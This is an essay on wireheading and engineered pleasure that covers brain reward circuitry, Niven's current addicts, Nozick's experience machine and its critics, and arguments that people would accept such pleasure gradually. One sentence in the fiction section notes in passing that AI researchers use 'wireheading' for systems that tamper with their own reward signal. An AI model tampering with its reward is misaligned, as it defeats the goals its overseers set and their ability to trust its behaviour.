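# Wireheading and engineered pleasure: would people refuse it or accept it?

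## What wireheading is and what the question asks

Wireheading means producing reward by acting directly on the brain's reward system, without the achievement or event that would normally cause it. In the classic example, a surgeon implants an electrode deep in a person's brain, and the person switches on a current to feel good. WordWeb similarly defines the verb *wirehead* as stimulating the pleasure centres directly, "bypassing natural sources of pleasure or satisfaction". Writers have since extended the word to drugs, simulated worlds and phone apps.

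Philosophers care whether people would want such a life because the answer bears on hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. If hedonism is right, a reliable source of intense pleasure should be close to the best thing anyone could have. Yet many people recoil from the wire when they hear it described, and critics of hedonism use this reaction as an argument against it. Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, complained that the idea tends to be a "conversation stopper" that critics cite to make pleasure-centred ethics look absurd. The recoil may be a considered judgement about what matters in life. It may also be a reaction to brain surgery, to the starving addicts of science fiction, or to the strangeness of the idea, in which case it could fade. Parents face a harder version of the choice because they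 make it for someone else.

### How the brain produces reward

The reward system is a set of connected brain regions that mark some events as worth repeating. When a hungry person eats, signals from the tongue and nose travel along nerves into the brain and eventually reach cells in the ventral tegmental area, a small region of the midbrain. These cells send fibres forward through the medial forebrain bundle and release the chemical dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. The dopamine release strengthens whatever behaviour came just before it. In laboratory animals, a delay of one second between an act and its reward can weaken the habit.

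Neuroscientists distinguish liking, the pleasure of getting a reward, from wanting, the motivation to seek it. Wanting can increase even when liking does not.

When the reward is food, a person ordinarily has to find it, eat it and taste it before this machinery runs, and a full stomach then ends the reward. An electrode skips those steps, because the current makes the fibres fire whether or not anything good has happened. At some sites in the brain, nothing comparable to fullness follows, which is part of why the rats that James Olds and Peter Milner wired up in the 1950s became famous.

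The electrode has to go deep into the brain. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who stimulated the brains of many patients during operations, concluded that current applied to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, could not produce joy or pleasure. Delgado (1969), in *Physical Control of the Mind*, agreed about the cortex but reported that patients with electrodes deep in the brain spontaneously described pleasure when the current flowed. The classic form of wireheading therefore requires serious brain surgery. A person could refuse it for that reason alone, and we would learn nothing from the refusal about how much they value pleasure.

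Drugs act on the same system chemically. Cocaine, for example, blocks cells from reabsorbing the dopamine they release, so the dopamine stays active longer. A designed environment acts on the reward system indirectly, through real sights and sounds that the system already responds to, and the designer controls their timing and quantity. For example, people normally need some standing among others to receive a burst of approval from them, but an app can deliver that burst, with a number and a sound, to a user who has no such standing.

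### The word and its fiction

The American science fiction writer Larry Niven gave wireheading its lasting form in a detective novella. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Organlegging*, the story first appeared as "The Organleggers" in the January 1969 issue of *Galaxy* magazine and was retitled "Death by Ecstasy" in a collection that same year. It opens in Los Angeles in 2123, where police enter the small apartment of a tenant nobody has seen for weeks. They find Owen Jennison, a former asteroid miner, grinning in an armchair, dead of starvation. A black cylinder sticks out of the top of his head, and a cord runs from it to a wall socket, as described in the opening pages reproduced in AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* listing. Niven calls the cylinder a droud, "a current addict's transformer".

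People in Niven's world have little sympathy for current addicts. As SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) explains, nobody can get a droud without knowing that addiction will follow, so the addicts have only themselves to blame. But the detective, Gil Hamilton, spent years mining asteroids with Jennison and refuses to believe that his friend chose this. Either Jennison killed himself, or somebody addicted him by force and made sure he could not get away. The plot therefore depends on enough people accepting the wire for the police to recognise a current addict on sight, and on Hamilton knowing Jennison well enough to be certain that he would have refused it.

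Reference works usually credit Niven with coining "wirehead" in "Death by Ecstasy", but the date is uncertain. In the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a reader who had browsed through a copy of the story found only "current addiction" there, and found "wirehead" in "The Defenseless Dead", a Gil Hamilton story of 1973. Another contributor remembered the word from William S. Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) but gave no page. A third pointed out that Cordwainer Smith had used the device, though not the word, in a story published in April 1959. None of this is careful scholarship, so it is safest to say only that Niven made the idea famous from 1969 and that the word became associated with his stories within a few years.

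Niven's Known Space novels also include the tasp, a device that stimulates a person's pleasure centre from a distance and needs no implant; using it on someone without their consent counts as a violation. In the same stories, the habit kills so many users that it creates evolutionary pressure against people without self-control. Louis Wu, the hero of *The Ringworld Engineers* (1980), is a wirehead trying to quit, and Goodreads' *The Ringworld Engineers Quotes* include the line that current addiction is "the youngest of mankind's sins". Spider Robinson's 1979 short story on the theme, "God Is an Iron", became a chapter of his novel *Mindkiller* (1982). One of its central characters, Karen Scholz, has tried to kill herself by leaving the current on permanently, so that she no longer wants food or drink. The word passed from fiction into computing slang, where a *wirehead* is a hardware hacker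 or an expert in local networks. AI researchers also use "wireheading" for systems that tamper with their own reward signal, which is a different subject.

These stories explain why most readers picture someone emaciated, alone and beyond help when wireheading comes up, but they aren't evidence of what real people would do. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, argues in HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism* that "pleasure-crazed rodents" have come to play the same symbolic role. The image of the emaciated wirehead combines several objections, and it is hard to tell which of them readers are responding to.

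SF Encyclopedia's *Drugs* collects many fictional examples of engineered pleasure. The best known is soma, the drug that keeps everyone content in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). In a 1956 satire, Frederik Pohl invented Cheery-Gum, which is harmless and not addictive but still looks set to destroy American society. Anyone who finds Cheery-Gum disturbing must object to something other than overdose or withdrawal. In Norman Spinrad's "No Direction Home" (1971), a drug-free "reality trip" turns out to be depressing, and plain reality is hard to sell once people can buy something nicer. In Greg Egan's *Reasons To Be Cheerful*, an illness makes a boy happier than he has ever been, even though he vomits three or four times a day and begins to lose his balance. He has neither chosen nor earned the pleasure, and it has nothing to do with how his life is going.

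### Wires, machines and products

People who argue about wireheading often run together three quite different things. "Engineered reward" is a convenient name for all of them.

A wire gives pleasure without any story, company or apparent achievement, and the user knows that they are sitting in a room with the current on. The essay *whats wrong with being wirehead* (2013) describes a refined version in which a computer keeps adjusting the stimulation so that the user always feels more pleasure than any alternative could offer. Euphoric drugs such as soma belong in the same category, since they also make people feel good without giving them anything to feel good about.

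Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that gives a person any experience they desire while their body lies in a tank. The user seems to be writing a novel or making a friend, but neither the novel nor the friend exists. Such a life could include effort, boredom and setbacks if the user wanted them, and it need not be especially pleasant from minute to minute.

Then there are ordinary products that companies design to reward their users, such as endless feeds, games with unpredictable prizes, and AI companions (chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support). These products work through the eyes and ears, in small doses during a normal day. They usually mix engineered reward with things people have good reason to want, such as news of a cousin's wedding. Strictly speaking, they are not wireheading, because they do not act directly on the reward system. They matter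 to the question because billions of people have already had the chance to accept or refuse them, which is not true of the other two.

Evidence about the wire, the experience machine or a video feed does not transfer easily to the others. Suppose a woman refuses the experience machine because she does not want to be deceived about her own life. That is no reason to refuse the wire, which involves no deception. If she would refuse the wire because it is empty, she might still enjoy the machine, which simulates an eventful life. And spending four hours a day on a video feed would not show that she wants the wire, since she may be using the feed to keep up with friends or put off a chore.

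### What counts as accepting

"Would people accept it?" is also several questions, because acceptance comes in grades:

- trying it once, out of curiosity or because a friend has one;
- using it habitually;
- endorsing that use on reflection, so that the user, thinking it over calmly, is glad to live this way;
- allowing it for one's child.

For example, a man might install a game on his phone without hesitation and play it for two hours every night. When asked about it, he says he wishes he had the evenings back, and when his nine-year-old daughter asks for the same game, he says no. He has accepted the game at the first two grades and refused it at the last two, so researchers would reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they looked only at his screen time or only at his answers.

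Not everyone moves through the grades in order. A person might think a life of engineered pleasure perfectly good and still decline the operation. A parent who would never use a mood implant might agree to one for a child whose depression nothing else had relieved. Niven's addicts know about the addiction before they sign up, so their first choice is informed, but it also determines all their later choices. After a year on the current, it is hard to establish whether they still endorse the habit, because the current affects everything they feel about it.

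Endorsement also differs from benefit, so finding that people would accept or refuse the wire would not settle whether it would be good for them. In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, Jeff Kaufman imagines a society in which people save for fifteen years and have the wire fitted at thirty, apart from a few holdouts who want to stay as they are. If happiness is all that matters, the holdouts' wishes count for almost nothing, and a government that wired them by force would be doing them a large favour. Kaufman finds the idea of forcing them repellent even if the pleasure is legitimate. A hedonist can reply that this repugnance comes from our experience of real governments, which seldom force people into anything good for them.

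### Where the positions part

One position is that people would refuse engineered pleasure because, besides feeling good, they want to do things, be a certain sort of person and stay in touch with the real world. Another is that people would accept it gradually, through many small, pleasant steps, and end up with a life they would have refused had they been offered it all at once. A third is that people should accept a better-designed form that raises well-being and leaves thought, motivation and relationships intact.

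Only the first two are predictions, and they conflict less than they seem to, since a person can sincerely refuse the package and still take the steps. The third is a recommendation, which could be correct even if nearly everyone refused. Its defenders disagree about whether it counts as wireheading. Gómez-Emilsson keeps the word and defines a wirehead broadly as anyone who has altered their own reward system with the aim of constant happiness. BLTC Research (2026), on a website of Pearce's, rejects the label. It distinguishes direct electrical reward, which it likens to a continuous injection of steroids, from a change to a person's hedonic set-point (the mood they tend to return to after good or bad news), which it likens to a naturally robust constitution.

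Part of the disagreement is about values, and no experiment will settle whether pleasure is the only thing that makes a life go well. But much of it depends on facts. If electrical brain stimulation produces mostly wanting and little liking, then compulsive use is poor evidence that users have found something good, and the promise of effortless bliss is less credible. People who turn down an imaginary machine in a survey may be attached to reality, or they may distrust the machine and show status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever state one is already in. Hours spent on feeds, games and AI companions may reflect a preference or addictive design, meaning product features that make stopping difficult. Parents may object to engineered reward as such or only to its side effects, and what they say may not match what they allow at home. The most important factual question for the future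 is how much of the resistance is due to defects that engineers could remove, such as the surgery, the addiction and the neglect of everything else, because that resistance would weaken as the devices improved.

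## The case that people would refuse

The main argument that people would refuse engineered pleasure comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine. Nozick expected most readers to turn the machine down, and he took this to show that people care about more than how their lives feel. Philosophers have since argued about why people refuse and whether their refusal is evidence about what makes a life good.

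### The two versions of the machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) had users pick two years of experiences from a large library, then leave the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two. In a second version, in *The Examined Life* (1989), he dropped the breaks and asked whether readers would connect for the rest of their lives.

The breaks had given even hedonists a reason to refuse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, when the philosopher Dan Weijers tested the 1974 wording, some participants objected that coming out every two years would be depressing. That objection to the schedule doesn't show whether reality matters.

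Most of the other details take away an easy excuse.

| Detail | Version | Excuse it removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A library of experiences drawn from other people's lives | Both | I might not think of the best experiences |
| Users do not know that they are in the machine | Both | Knowing would spoil the pleasure |
| Everyone else can connect too | Both | Other people need me |
| Readers should ignore who services the machines | 1974 | Somebody has to keep them running |
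| The distress before connecting is brief | 1974 | The moment of connecting would be horrible |
| Friendly, trustworthy aliens supply the machines | 1989 | The operators might exploit me |
| An optional random device adds uncertainty | 1989 | A life planned in advance would be dull |

The third detail removes duties to others as a reason to refuse. If a woman's elderly father can have a machine of his own, he no longer needs her to stay out of hers to look after him. She may still want to be with him, but that is an attachment rather than a duty, and Nozick wanted readers to keep their attachments when deciding.

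In 1989 Nozick asked whether connecting to the machine would be the very best life, or tie for best, as it should if only feelings count. He also excluded escape from a life of torture as a reason to connect, since almost anyone would leave such a life.

### Nozick's reasons for refusing

In 1974, Nozick gave three reasons not to connect to a machine that could provide any experience. First, people want to do certain things, and often they want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. Second, people want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought that someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind, witty or anything else. He called connecting "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines its user to a world that people have made, with no contact with any deeper reality.

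Nozick then imagined better machines to see whether they would resolve these complaints. A transformation machine would turn users into the sort of person they want to be, and a result machine would produce in the world whatever results users would have produced themselves. He still found something missing, because the machines would be living people's lives for them.

By 1989, Nozick based his case mainly on the value of contact with reality. He asked readers to imagine their children deeply satisfied, but only because they are deceived. Critics pretend to admire their work, their partners hide affairs, and their own children secretly detest them. Few parents would wish for that, however happy their children felt. Nozick also found it distressing that each user is alone in a private illusion. He thought that putting everyone in the same tank with a shared illusion would help, but not enough.

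He objected to spending a whole life on the machine, which is a narrower refusal than people sometimes assume. He allowed that a spell on it might teach people something and that its pleasures could be "quite acceptable in limited doses", so he didn't object to someone trying it once or using it now and then.

The wish to do things and to be someone applies with more force to the wire, since the current doesn't even simulate an activity, but the worry about deception doesn't carry over. *The Examined Life* also compares two lives with the same total happiness, one that keeps getting better and one that keeps getting worse. Nozick thought most people would prefer the improving life, and would give up some happiness to have it. A wire that runs at full strength from the first day offers no improvement, although an engineer could meet that objection by turning the current up slowly.

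### What a refusal would prove

The simplest argument against hedonism is that if it were true, nearly all reasonable people would connect to an experience machine, but nearly all of them would refuse, so hedonism is false. The first premise is doubtful because reasonable people often fail to want what is good for them. Another argument concludes that reality is valuable because most people value it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people also value wealth, and it doesn't follow that someone who is indifferent to wealth is mistaken.

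Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, traced the error to the word "matters", which can mean that people care about something or that it makes their lives go better. He also imagined a world in which tobacco companies add a chemical that makes everyone crave cigarettes for their own sake. The smokers get no pleasure from smoking, neglect everything else and refuse a cure. It is hard to believe that smoking makes their lives good, even though nearly everyone wants to smoke.

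Nozick would probably have agreed. He wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, therefore reads the question "Would you plug in?" as a way to get readers to see that plugging in would not be best for a person. If hedonism implies that it would be best, hedonism is false. On this reading, Nozick offers no argument for the crucial premise that plugging in would not be best. He relies on readers finding it obvious, and Bramble notes that even some philosophers sympathetic to hedonism do.

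A more careful argument, which Weijers published with Vanessa Schouten in 2013, treats the refusal as something to explain. In outline, as Weijers and Nicholls (2018) present it:

1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. Even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
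4. The best explanation of that, in turn, is that reality is good for people in its own right.
5. Hedonism implies that only pleasure is good for people in its own right, so it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

This version avoids the leap from what people value to what is valuable, but its strength depends on how good its explanations are. Weijers and Nicholls themselves reject the third step, mainly because status quo bias may explain the answers better. A hedonist can also accept the third step and give another account of how people came to care about reality.

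A prediction that people would refuse can be correct whatever their reasons are. A man who turns down a wireheading device because he is afraid of needles has still refused it, even if he would accept one without needles.

### Two lives that feel the same

Several philosophers have tried to avoid fears of this kind by using examples that involve no choice. In Shelly Kagan's example, two businessmen die believing that they had loving families, successful businesses and the respect of their communities. One was right, but the other had an unfaithful wife, children and neighbours who were using him, and a partner who was stealing from the business. Their lives felt the same, so hedonism implies that they went equally well, which most people find hard to accept. But some of this reaction may be anger at the family, and no one betrays the user of an experience machine.

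Roger Crisp's version of the experience machine compares two lives. One person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and shows courage and love, while another has exactly the same experiences inside a machine. Nobody has to move from one life to the other, which removes the usual source of status quo bias. Crisp is a hedonist, but he concedes that most people will recoil from calling the two lives equal. *How to Use the Experience Machine* (Lin, 2015) turns the comparison into a short argument: the person in the real world has higher well-being; if hedonism is true, that person does not; so hedonism is false. Lin thinks the case gives some reason to reject hedonism but does not decisively rule it out.

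Weijers and Nicholls object that the real life comes with a "freebie". Say both lives score 7 out of 10 for experience, while one scores 9 for contact with reality and the other scores 1. Anyone less than completely certain that reality is worthless should pick the first life, even if they think there is only a one in a hundred chance that reality matters, because they give up no pleasure to get it. The preference therefore shows very little about how much people value reality, and Weijers and Nicholls want comparisons in which people have to give up pleasure for it. Bramble, by contrast, finds it fairly natural to say that two lives that feel identical are equally good, and thinks that Lin's version weakens Nozick's case.

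Both objections matter here because anyone selling a wire or a machine would be offering more pleasure, not the same amount. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) describes a view on which reality is good for people but a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs it. Someone in constant pain, alone and with no hope of improvement, could hold this view and consistently choose to connect. So even if the identical-lives argument defeats hedonism, many non-hedonists might still accept the machine if it offered enough extra pleasure.

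### Caring about reality without a theory of well-being

People can also refuse without claiming that reality is good for them. Suppose a woman has spent years trying to find out what happened to her grandfather in a war. Someone offers her an invented record, more comforting than the truth, and a pill that will make her believe it. She may refuse both simply because she wants to know what happened to him, even if the truth would make her miserable.

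Someone who wants friends and knowledge would lose more in some machines than in others. If other real people shared the simulation and everyone knew it was a simulation, she could still have friends and learn things. A machine that surrounded her with unconscious characters and fed her false evidence would take away nearly everything she wanted. Nozick's machine is closer to the second kind, so refusing it doesn't show that people would refuse every simulated world.

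The essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, from the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an argument with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be far more fun than real research. The essay's author agreed that this was possible but said he would make sure never to take them. Stock was surprised, because he had assumed people would choose the more enjoyable option.

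A sceptic can say that the author misunderstands his own motives. On this view, what people call valuing discovery is really expecting a rewarding feeling, and they would lose interest if discoveries stopped feeling good. Someone who fully understood the brain's reward system would then see that the pill supplies the feeling they had always wanted, and would take it.

Wanting and liking can occur separately, so the fact that people pursue discovery does not show that they are pursuing a feeling. Learning how a desire works need not weaken it either. A father who reads a textbook on the hormones behind parental attachment does not usually become willing to give up his daughter in exchange for the hormones. Knowing more might change some people's minds but not others'. This is hard to test because full information would presumably include knowing what the wire feels like. People can learn that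 only by using it, which may change what they want.

### Experience Machine n.0

Nozick asks whether one adult would plug into the machine for their own life. Frischmann and Selinger (2020), in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, describe a version that nobody plugs into. Their "Experience Machine n.0" is a network of sensors and automated systems that covers the Earth and gives every human being as much happiness as possible at the lowest social cost. They imagine large companies building it piece by piece over several decades, and ask readers whether anyone should build it.

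This changes the problem because whoever builds the system chooses for everybody, including people not yet born, and no ordinary world is left for those who would rather live outside it. Frischmann and Selinger suspect that few people who thought it over would build it, and they expect even committed hedonists to hesitate before forcing such a life on others.

Frischmann and Selinger also consider how the system would keep costs down. People adjust their hopes to their circumstances, so the cheapest way to satisfy billions of them may be to give them tastes that are easy to satisfy. The result could be a population of contented fools, or possibly of happy sages if teaching refined pleasures proved worth the expense. Either way, the system would decide what people came to want. Frischmann and Selinger object to this loss of free will more than to any particular pleasure.

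When Frischmann and Selinger put the case to the philosopher Peter Singer, he did not refuse. He called himself "a sufficiently hardcore hedonist" to treat democracy as a means, and said that the best possible happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be worth more. Frischmann and Selinger admit that the choice becomes difficult if the only alternative is the present world, unchanged, with all its misery, but they answer that we could build better worlds than either.

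The thought experiment shows a weakness in the prediction that people would refuse. Children born into such a world would never be offered a choice, and they would grow up with tastes suited to what it provides. Any refusal would have to come from the generation that builds it, at each of many small steps, most of which would look like a convenience. Frischmann and Selinger concede that earlier generations shaped our present resistance in a similar way. They argue that we should still respect it, because letting people choose makes sense only if they can choose freely, and it would be wrong to deny later generations that ability. This argument concerns what we owe our descendants, and it doesn't show that people will meet that obligation.

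### Did pleasure create the preference for reality?

Silverstein accepts that most people would refuse the machine and uses psychology to explain why. When an activity makes someone happy, their desire for it grows stronger until they want it for its own sake. A student takes up philosophy because it is enjoyable and ends up wanting to do it even on days when it is not. People who chase happiness directly tend to be disappointed, so their desire for happiness weakens. Deception nearly always ends in suffering, so people learn to want the truth. By the time they hear about the machine, they are strongly attached to reality and have little desire to pursue pleasure directly.

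These habits serve people well in ordinary life. The machine is a rare case in which deception doesn't reduce happiness and pursuing pleasure directly works, so Silverstein thinks people's reactions to it are unreliable. He goes further and claims that, since happiness lies behind all our desires, those desires are evidence that happiness is the only thing good for us in itself.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein's argument depends on people being motivated only by pleasure, which their refusal to enter the machine seems to contradict. This is not quite fair to Silverstein, who says plainly that people come to want other things for their own sake. Bramble's questions are harder to answer. He asks how a desire for reality turns into the judgement that reality is good for people in general, and which judgements about well-being we could still trust if we can't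 trust this one. He also thinks life in the machine would be bad, even though he doubts he has any basic desire for contact with reality.

Lin disputes the further claim that pleasure's role in forming our desires shows that pleasure is the only good. Even if evolution gave us our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, that would not show that reproduction is the only good. Lin's objection seems right, and it leaves Silverstein with the weaker conclusion that our reactions to the machine are less trustworthy than they feel.

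But if he is right that people value reality because illusions have usually hurt them, it is less certain that they would refuse. A child who grows up with pleasant, harmless illusions would have less reason to value reality.

### Do moral concerns leak into the judgement?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend a hedonist form of utilitarianism, give a different reply to the identical-lives argument. Crisp's real novelist and scientist contributes something to the world and the person in the machine does not. Readers may notice that the real life is morally better and mistake this for its being better for the person living it.

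Concern for other people can be partly ruled out as the reason for refusing by removing anyone who might benefit or suffer from the choice. In Lin's version, as Weijers and Nicholls describe it, nobody cares about or depends on the man in the machine. Rowland asked people to advise a stranger named Boris, who had to choose between a real life and an equally happy machine life, and told them to ignore the effects on his family, his friends and society. More than nine in ten still chose reality. The survey had no option for calling the lives equal, but only one of those who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. The freebie problem still applies, since Boris gives up no happiness by choosing reality.

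Telling people to set morality aside does not guarantee that they can do it. A stricter test could compare two hermits who both remember climbing a mountain and never mention it to anyone, though only one of them climbed it. If the real climb still seems better for the climber, the reason cannot be that it contributed something to the world. Silverstein thinks that Nozick's stipulations deal with moral duties well enough, but he would suspect that other judgements still affect the answer. We may admire the real climb, or think it a worthier use of human abilities, without its making the hermit any better off. James Griffin, a philosopher who rejects hedonism, insists that he prefers reality because it would make his own life better for him. Silverstein doubts that anyone can separate these judgements so cleanly, and no version of the thought experiment has yet shown that people can.

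Answers that break the rules of the thought experiment do much less damage to the prediction that people would refuse. In a study by Guido Löhr, some philosophers turned down the experience machine with answers such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son". These answers broke the rules, but people would still have their families to think about if the offer were real.

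## The case that people would accept it by degrees

Nozick asks his reader to make one decision, for life, knowing everything on offer. People who expect engineered pleasure to be accepted think nobody will ever face that decision. They expect a long series of cheap products, each a little better than the last and each easy to give up.

### One hour at a time

In *Choosing the experience machine*, an essay for the Niskanen Center think tank, Lindsey (2023) shares Nozick's aversion to the machine but thinks Nozick seriously overestimated how attached people are to reality. Lindsey doesn't trust a hypothetical question about the rest of one's life to measure that attachment, and would rather look at how people choose to spend their time from minute to minute.

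Small choices can add up to a life that nobody intended. Suppose a man adds five minutes of on-screen entertainment to his day every month. After eight years he is spending eight hours a day on it. He might have been appalled if someone had offered him all eight hours at once, but he only ever decided whether to add another five minutes.

Nozick's reasons for refusing the experience machine don't identify a point at which someone who increases his use gradually should stop. Five more minutes won't make him any less kind or witty, and Nozick himself had no objection to limited doses. Status quo bias makes people more likely to refuse a whole new life, but here it makes them more likely to continue, because last month's habit is the status quo and cutting back feels like a loss.

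Lindsey does not object to experience machines as such, and he counts cave paintings, epic poems, plays and novels among them. He points out that people have panicked about them before, as when England's Roundheads banned the theatre from 1642 to 1660. But he thinks the older machines enriched lives centred on people and projects, while screens, which Americans use for about seven hours a day, increasingly replace such lives. He thinks virtual company becomes more attractive when friendships are harder to form, and that easy pleasures may then dull the appetite for company that takes effort.

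If that is right, each step makes the next one easier. Lindsey's evidence is mostly that people marry less and see fewer friends as screens spread, which can't show how much one trend causes the other. He also describes users who know they are hooked and can't stop. They don't endorse their habit, so their example supports only part of the claim that people accept engineered reward.

### Products that get stronger

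The man in the example changes his own habits while the entertainment stays the same. Graham (2010), a programmer and start-up investor, argues in *The Acceleration of Addictiveness* that the products change too. He observes that hard liquor, cigarettes, heroin and crack are all concentrated forms of something milder. He attributes this to ordinary technological progress, which makes things do more of what people want. People welcome the process when it improves solar cells and fear it when it turns opium into heroin, but he thinks it is the same process. He concludes that a society could restrict the bad kind of progress only in a limited way without becoming a police state, and that the restrictions would also slow the good kind.

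In a reply to Graham, also titled *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, Berkun objects that technology is only a kind of power, like a hammer that can build a house or kill a neighbour, and that whether it becomes progress depends on how people use it. This is a fair correction to Graham's wording, but it doesn't undermine his prediction as long as companies earn more from products that people find hard to put down.

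Graham expects two meanings of "normal" to diverge: what most people do, and what works best for a person. He expects that anyone trying to live well will then look eccentric. Societies do develop customs that protect against new addictions, which he calls antibodies. When he was a child, his parents kept ashtrays for guests although neither of them smoked, but smoking has since become a seedy habit that people pursue outside office doors. Customs took about 100 years to adjust to smoking, however, and he worries that new addictions will arrive faster than customs can adjust.

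That estimate comes from a single case. It took much of the century to discover that smoking kills, so customs might adjust sooner to a product whose harm shows up quickly. Graham's own experience is more troubling for anyone who plans to refuse. He writes that he had avoided most addictions but became addicted to the internet "because it became addictive while I was using it". He never had a clear chance to refuse, because other people improved something he already used.

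### From gadgets to the brain

Lindsey and Graham write mainly about products that work through the senses. In *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) extend the same progression to brain electrodes and ask whether wireheading could threaten civilisation.

Turchin and Denkenberger begin by saying that ways to get pleasure without serving a biological need are multiplying exponentially while their prices fall. In ancient times people had only a few, such as alcohol, opium and gambling. Contact with the Americas brought tobacco and cocaine to Europe, chemists later added heroin and LSD, and by the early 2000s there were thousands of psychoactive drugs. Turchin and Denkenberger give examples, such as a yeast that researchers engineered in 2015 to make the opioid hydrocodone, but no measured trend.

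Some ways of inducing pleasure need no special material, so the police have no supply to cut off. One example is the "choking game" among teenagers, which spreads by word of mouth and video and killed at least 82 young people in the United States between 1995 and 2007. Brain stimulation could spread in the same way if millions of people already had implants for other purposes and somebody worked out how to change the settings.

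Turchin and Denkenberger's third claim is that electrical reward may not lose its effect through tolerance, as drugs do, because a current acts on the neurons directly. This claim is less secure than the others. They warn that electrodes degrade and that stronger currents could kill neurons, and their main human example is one patient who used a pain implant compulsively.

Surgery is still an obstacle. Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that anyone not already addicted would take the risk of deep brain stimulation for pleasure. When they wrote, it cost 30,000 to 50,000 dollars and carried about a 3 per cent chance of bleeding in the brain. But they imagine a more gradual route. If future implants consisted of tiny particles that users could move around inside their own brains, people might install them for some respectable purpose and then shift them a little closer to the reward system each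 time, much as some drug users move from light drugs to heavy ones. This is speculation about a technology that doesn't exist, but it shows how someone could end up with the classic wire without ever agreeing to an operation for it.

They expect that people absorbed in pleasure would work less, neglect their health and have fewer children, and that the population would slowly decline. Mass unemployment combined with a basic income could speed this up by giving people free time and enough money to fill it. The most dangerous product would harm users at a moderate pace. If it killed them within a week, everyone else would avoid it, and if it took centuries, societies would have time to respond. It would also look harmless at first, as a prescribed painkiller does. Unlike plague victims, its users wouldn't mind succumbing and might recruit their friends.

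Even so, Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that reward stimulation alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction. They find it hard to imagine everybody doing the same thing at once. Different pleasures compete for attention, and someone who moves among many of them lives something like an ordinary life. They think stimulation could contribute to a collapse that also had other causes, and that the collapse might eventually lead to extinction.

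### What happened with earlier intoxicants

People have had access to strong artificial rewards for centuries, so history offers a partial test. Turchin and Denkenberger concede that addictions have never reached a globally catastrophic level, because they either progressed slowly enough for societies to respond or affected only a small part of the population. Most people know that hard drugs exist, could get them, and don't try them. Graham also thinks most people can coexist with alcohol. Taking several small steps doesn't commit someone to taking the next one, and many drinkers have stayed at two glasses of wine for forty years.

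This record is strong evidence against the idea that people will take any reward on offer. It is weaker evidence against gradual acceptance, because heroin has a terrible reputation and the prediction is about things that seem harmless. Cigarettes seemed harmless, and smoking became a normal habit even though, by one estimate that Turchin and Denkenberger cite, it shortens a smoker's life by an average of ten years.

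How suddenly a society encounters a new pleasure also seems to matter. Alcohol devastated some native peoples of Siberia and North America, who met it suddenly, but has caused much milder problems in France, which has a long tradition of drinking wine. Turchin and Denkenberger mention genetic differences as another cause.

Adapting to a new pleasure can mean accepting it. Turchin and Denkenberger say that societies either ban a new pleasure or make room for its lighter forms. Wine with dinner and coffee at work are lighter forms, and hardly anyone now thinks of them as engineered reward. Turchin and Denkenberger also say that alcoholism is declining in Russia as people find better alternatives in social networks and games. A public health official could call that a success, while someone who predicts gradual acceptance could say that people have switched from one source of pleasure to another.

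### Who has the children?

Even if most people accept, their great-grandchildren might still refuse, according to the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2006). Miller suggests that aliens got addicted to computer games, which would explain why we have seen no sign of intelligent life even though it should be common in the galaxy.

Miller reasons that evolved minds pursue cues that used to go with reproductive success, such as sweet food and attractive mates, rather than reproductive success itself. Technology can produce these cues more easily than the real thing, and he calls the result "fake fitness". Watching *Friends* takes less effort than maintaining real friendships, and filming a space adventure is far easier than colonising space. Entertainment therefore replaces achievement, and talented engineers design games instead of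 rockets. He expects most intelligent species to dwindle as they devote more to their pleasures and less to their children.

But some people resist more than others, partly for inherited reasons. Those who resist will have more children, and over time the survivors will come to value hard work and child-rearing and abhor drugs, virtual entertainment and contraception. Miller thinks religious fundamentalists and anti-consumerism activists are already developing these attitudes and will "inherit the earth".

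Some of his evidence is weak. He treats the leading patent holders of 2005, among them IBM and Canon, as a sign that invention has turned to virtual entertainment, though such companies also make office equipment. People also have small families for many reasons unrelated to entertainment. But the arithmetic of selection is sound, and an invented example shows how powerful selection can be.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 5 refuse engineered pleasure and 95 accept it. The accepters exactly replace themselves in each generation, and the refusers leave 2.5 times as many descendants per person. If every child of a refuser also refuses, there are 95 accepters and 12.5 refusers after one generation, so refusers make up about 12% of the group. Their share rises to about 45% after three generations and 67% after four.

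The next table compares that case with two others in which some of the refusers' children leave and live like everyone else. Nobody from outside joins the refusers.

| Generation | All children stay | 85% stay | 50% stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 12% | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 25% | 18% | 7% |
| 3 | 45% | 31% | 8% |
| 4 | 67% | 44% | 9% |
| Long run | 100% | 75% | 17% |

If refusers have *k* times as many children as accepters and a fraction *r* of those children remain refusers, the refusers' long-run share of the population is (*kr* − 1)/(*k* − 1), as long as *kr* is greater than 1. With *k* at 2.5, their share can grow only if more than 40% of their children remain refusers. Below that, it shrinks towards zero.

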